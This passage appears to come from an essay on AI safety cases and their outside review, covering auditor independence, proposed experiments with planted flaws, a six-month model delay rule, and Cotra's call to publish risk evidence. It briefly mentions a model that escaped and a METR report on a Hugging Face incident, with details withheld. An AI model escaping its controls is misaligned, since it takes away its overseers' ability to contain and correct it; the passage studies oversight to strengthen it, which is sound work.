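If they approve 90% of the dangerous ones, the chance is 9.1%, hardly lower than the 10% before the review. The process could then increase the total risk if governments relied on it and dropped other restrictions.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is evidence that a company can resist this pressure, at least when it has only a moderate amount to lose. It doesn't show that outside auditors would reject a company's most important model just after a competitor had released a better one. Auditors would be more independent if a public fee paid for their work and the company couldn't choose them.

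A direct test would be to plant flaws in some safety cases without telling reviewers which cases are flawed. SaferAI's test with falsified probabilities was a small version of this. A larger trial could also vary the pressure on reviewers, for example by telling some that a rejection would delay a major product. Even if reviewers caught 20 out of 20 flaws, they could still miss up to 14% of such flaws in general, at 95% confidence.

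The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts whether safety cases improve the reasoning of the people who write them. A team that has already decided to release a model may show the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about. Supporters can answer, as they did to Leveson, that a written argument lets other people find the mistakes. The outside review of the Gemini case is an example, and OpenAI's dissent reports make someone responsible for looking for mistakes before training continues.

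Researchers could settle part of this disagreement with an experiment. They could give several teams the same evidence about a model with a hidden fault, then ask half the teams to write a safety case and the other half to write an ordinary risk report. If the safety case teams found the fault more often, or changed their decisions more often after finding it, the format would have improved their reasoning. All the teams should have equal time, because otherwise the safety case teams might do better only because they worked longer.

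Westover's own stopgap avoids most of these problems of judgement. It would restrict AI research by law, for example by banning companies from using models less than six months old for that research. A regulator can check a model's age much more easily than a complex safety argument. But the same delay would apply to safe and dangerous models, and companies could use a dangerous one after six months even if nobody had fixed it. A government could require models to both wait six months and pass review.

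### Publishing the evidence before verifying it

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to concentrate on verification because the companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or disprove and don't cover all the important questions. For example, an auditor checking OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk would first have to decide what "sufficiently" means. Cotra works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

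Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

The main difficulty is that some evidence can't be public. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and companies want to protect their research. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR left the prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face incident. Auditors with confidential access can check such material, and decisions about current models can't wait until scientists agree on standards. Publishing more evidence would improve verification, but verification doesn't necessarily have to wait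 for it.

Two groups of experts could assess the same model, one with only the published evidence and the other with full access, to show how much the public safety case leaves out. If they reached similar conclusions, publication would be enough for most purposes. If the group with full access found much higher risks, a public safety case would be a poor basis for deployment without confidential review. The redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggest that the difference could be large.
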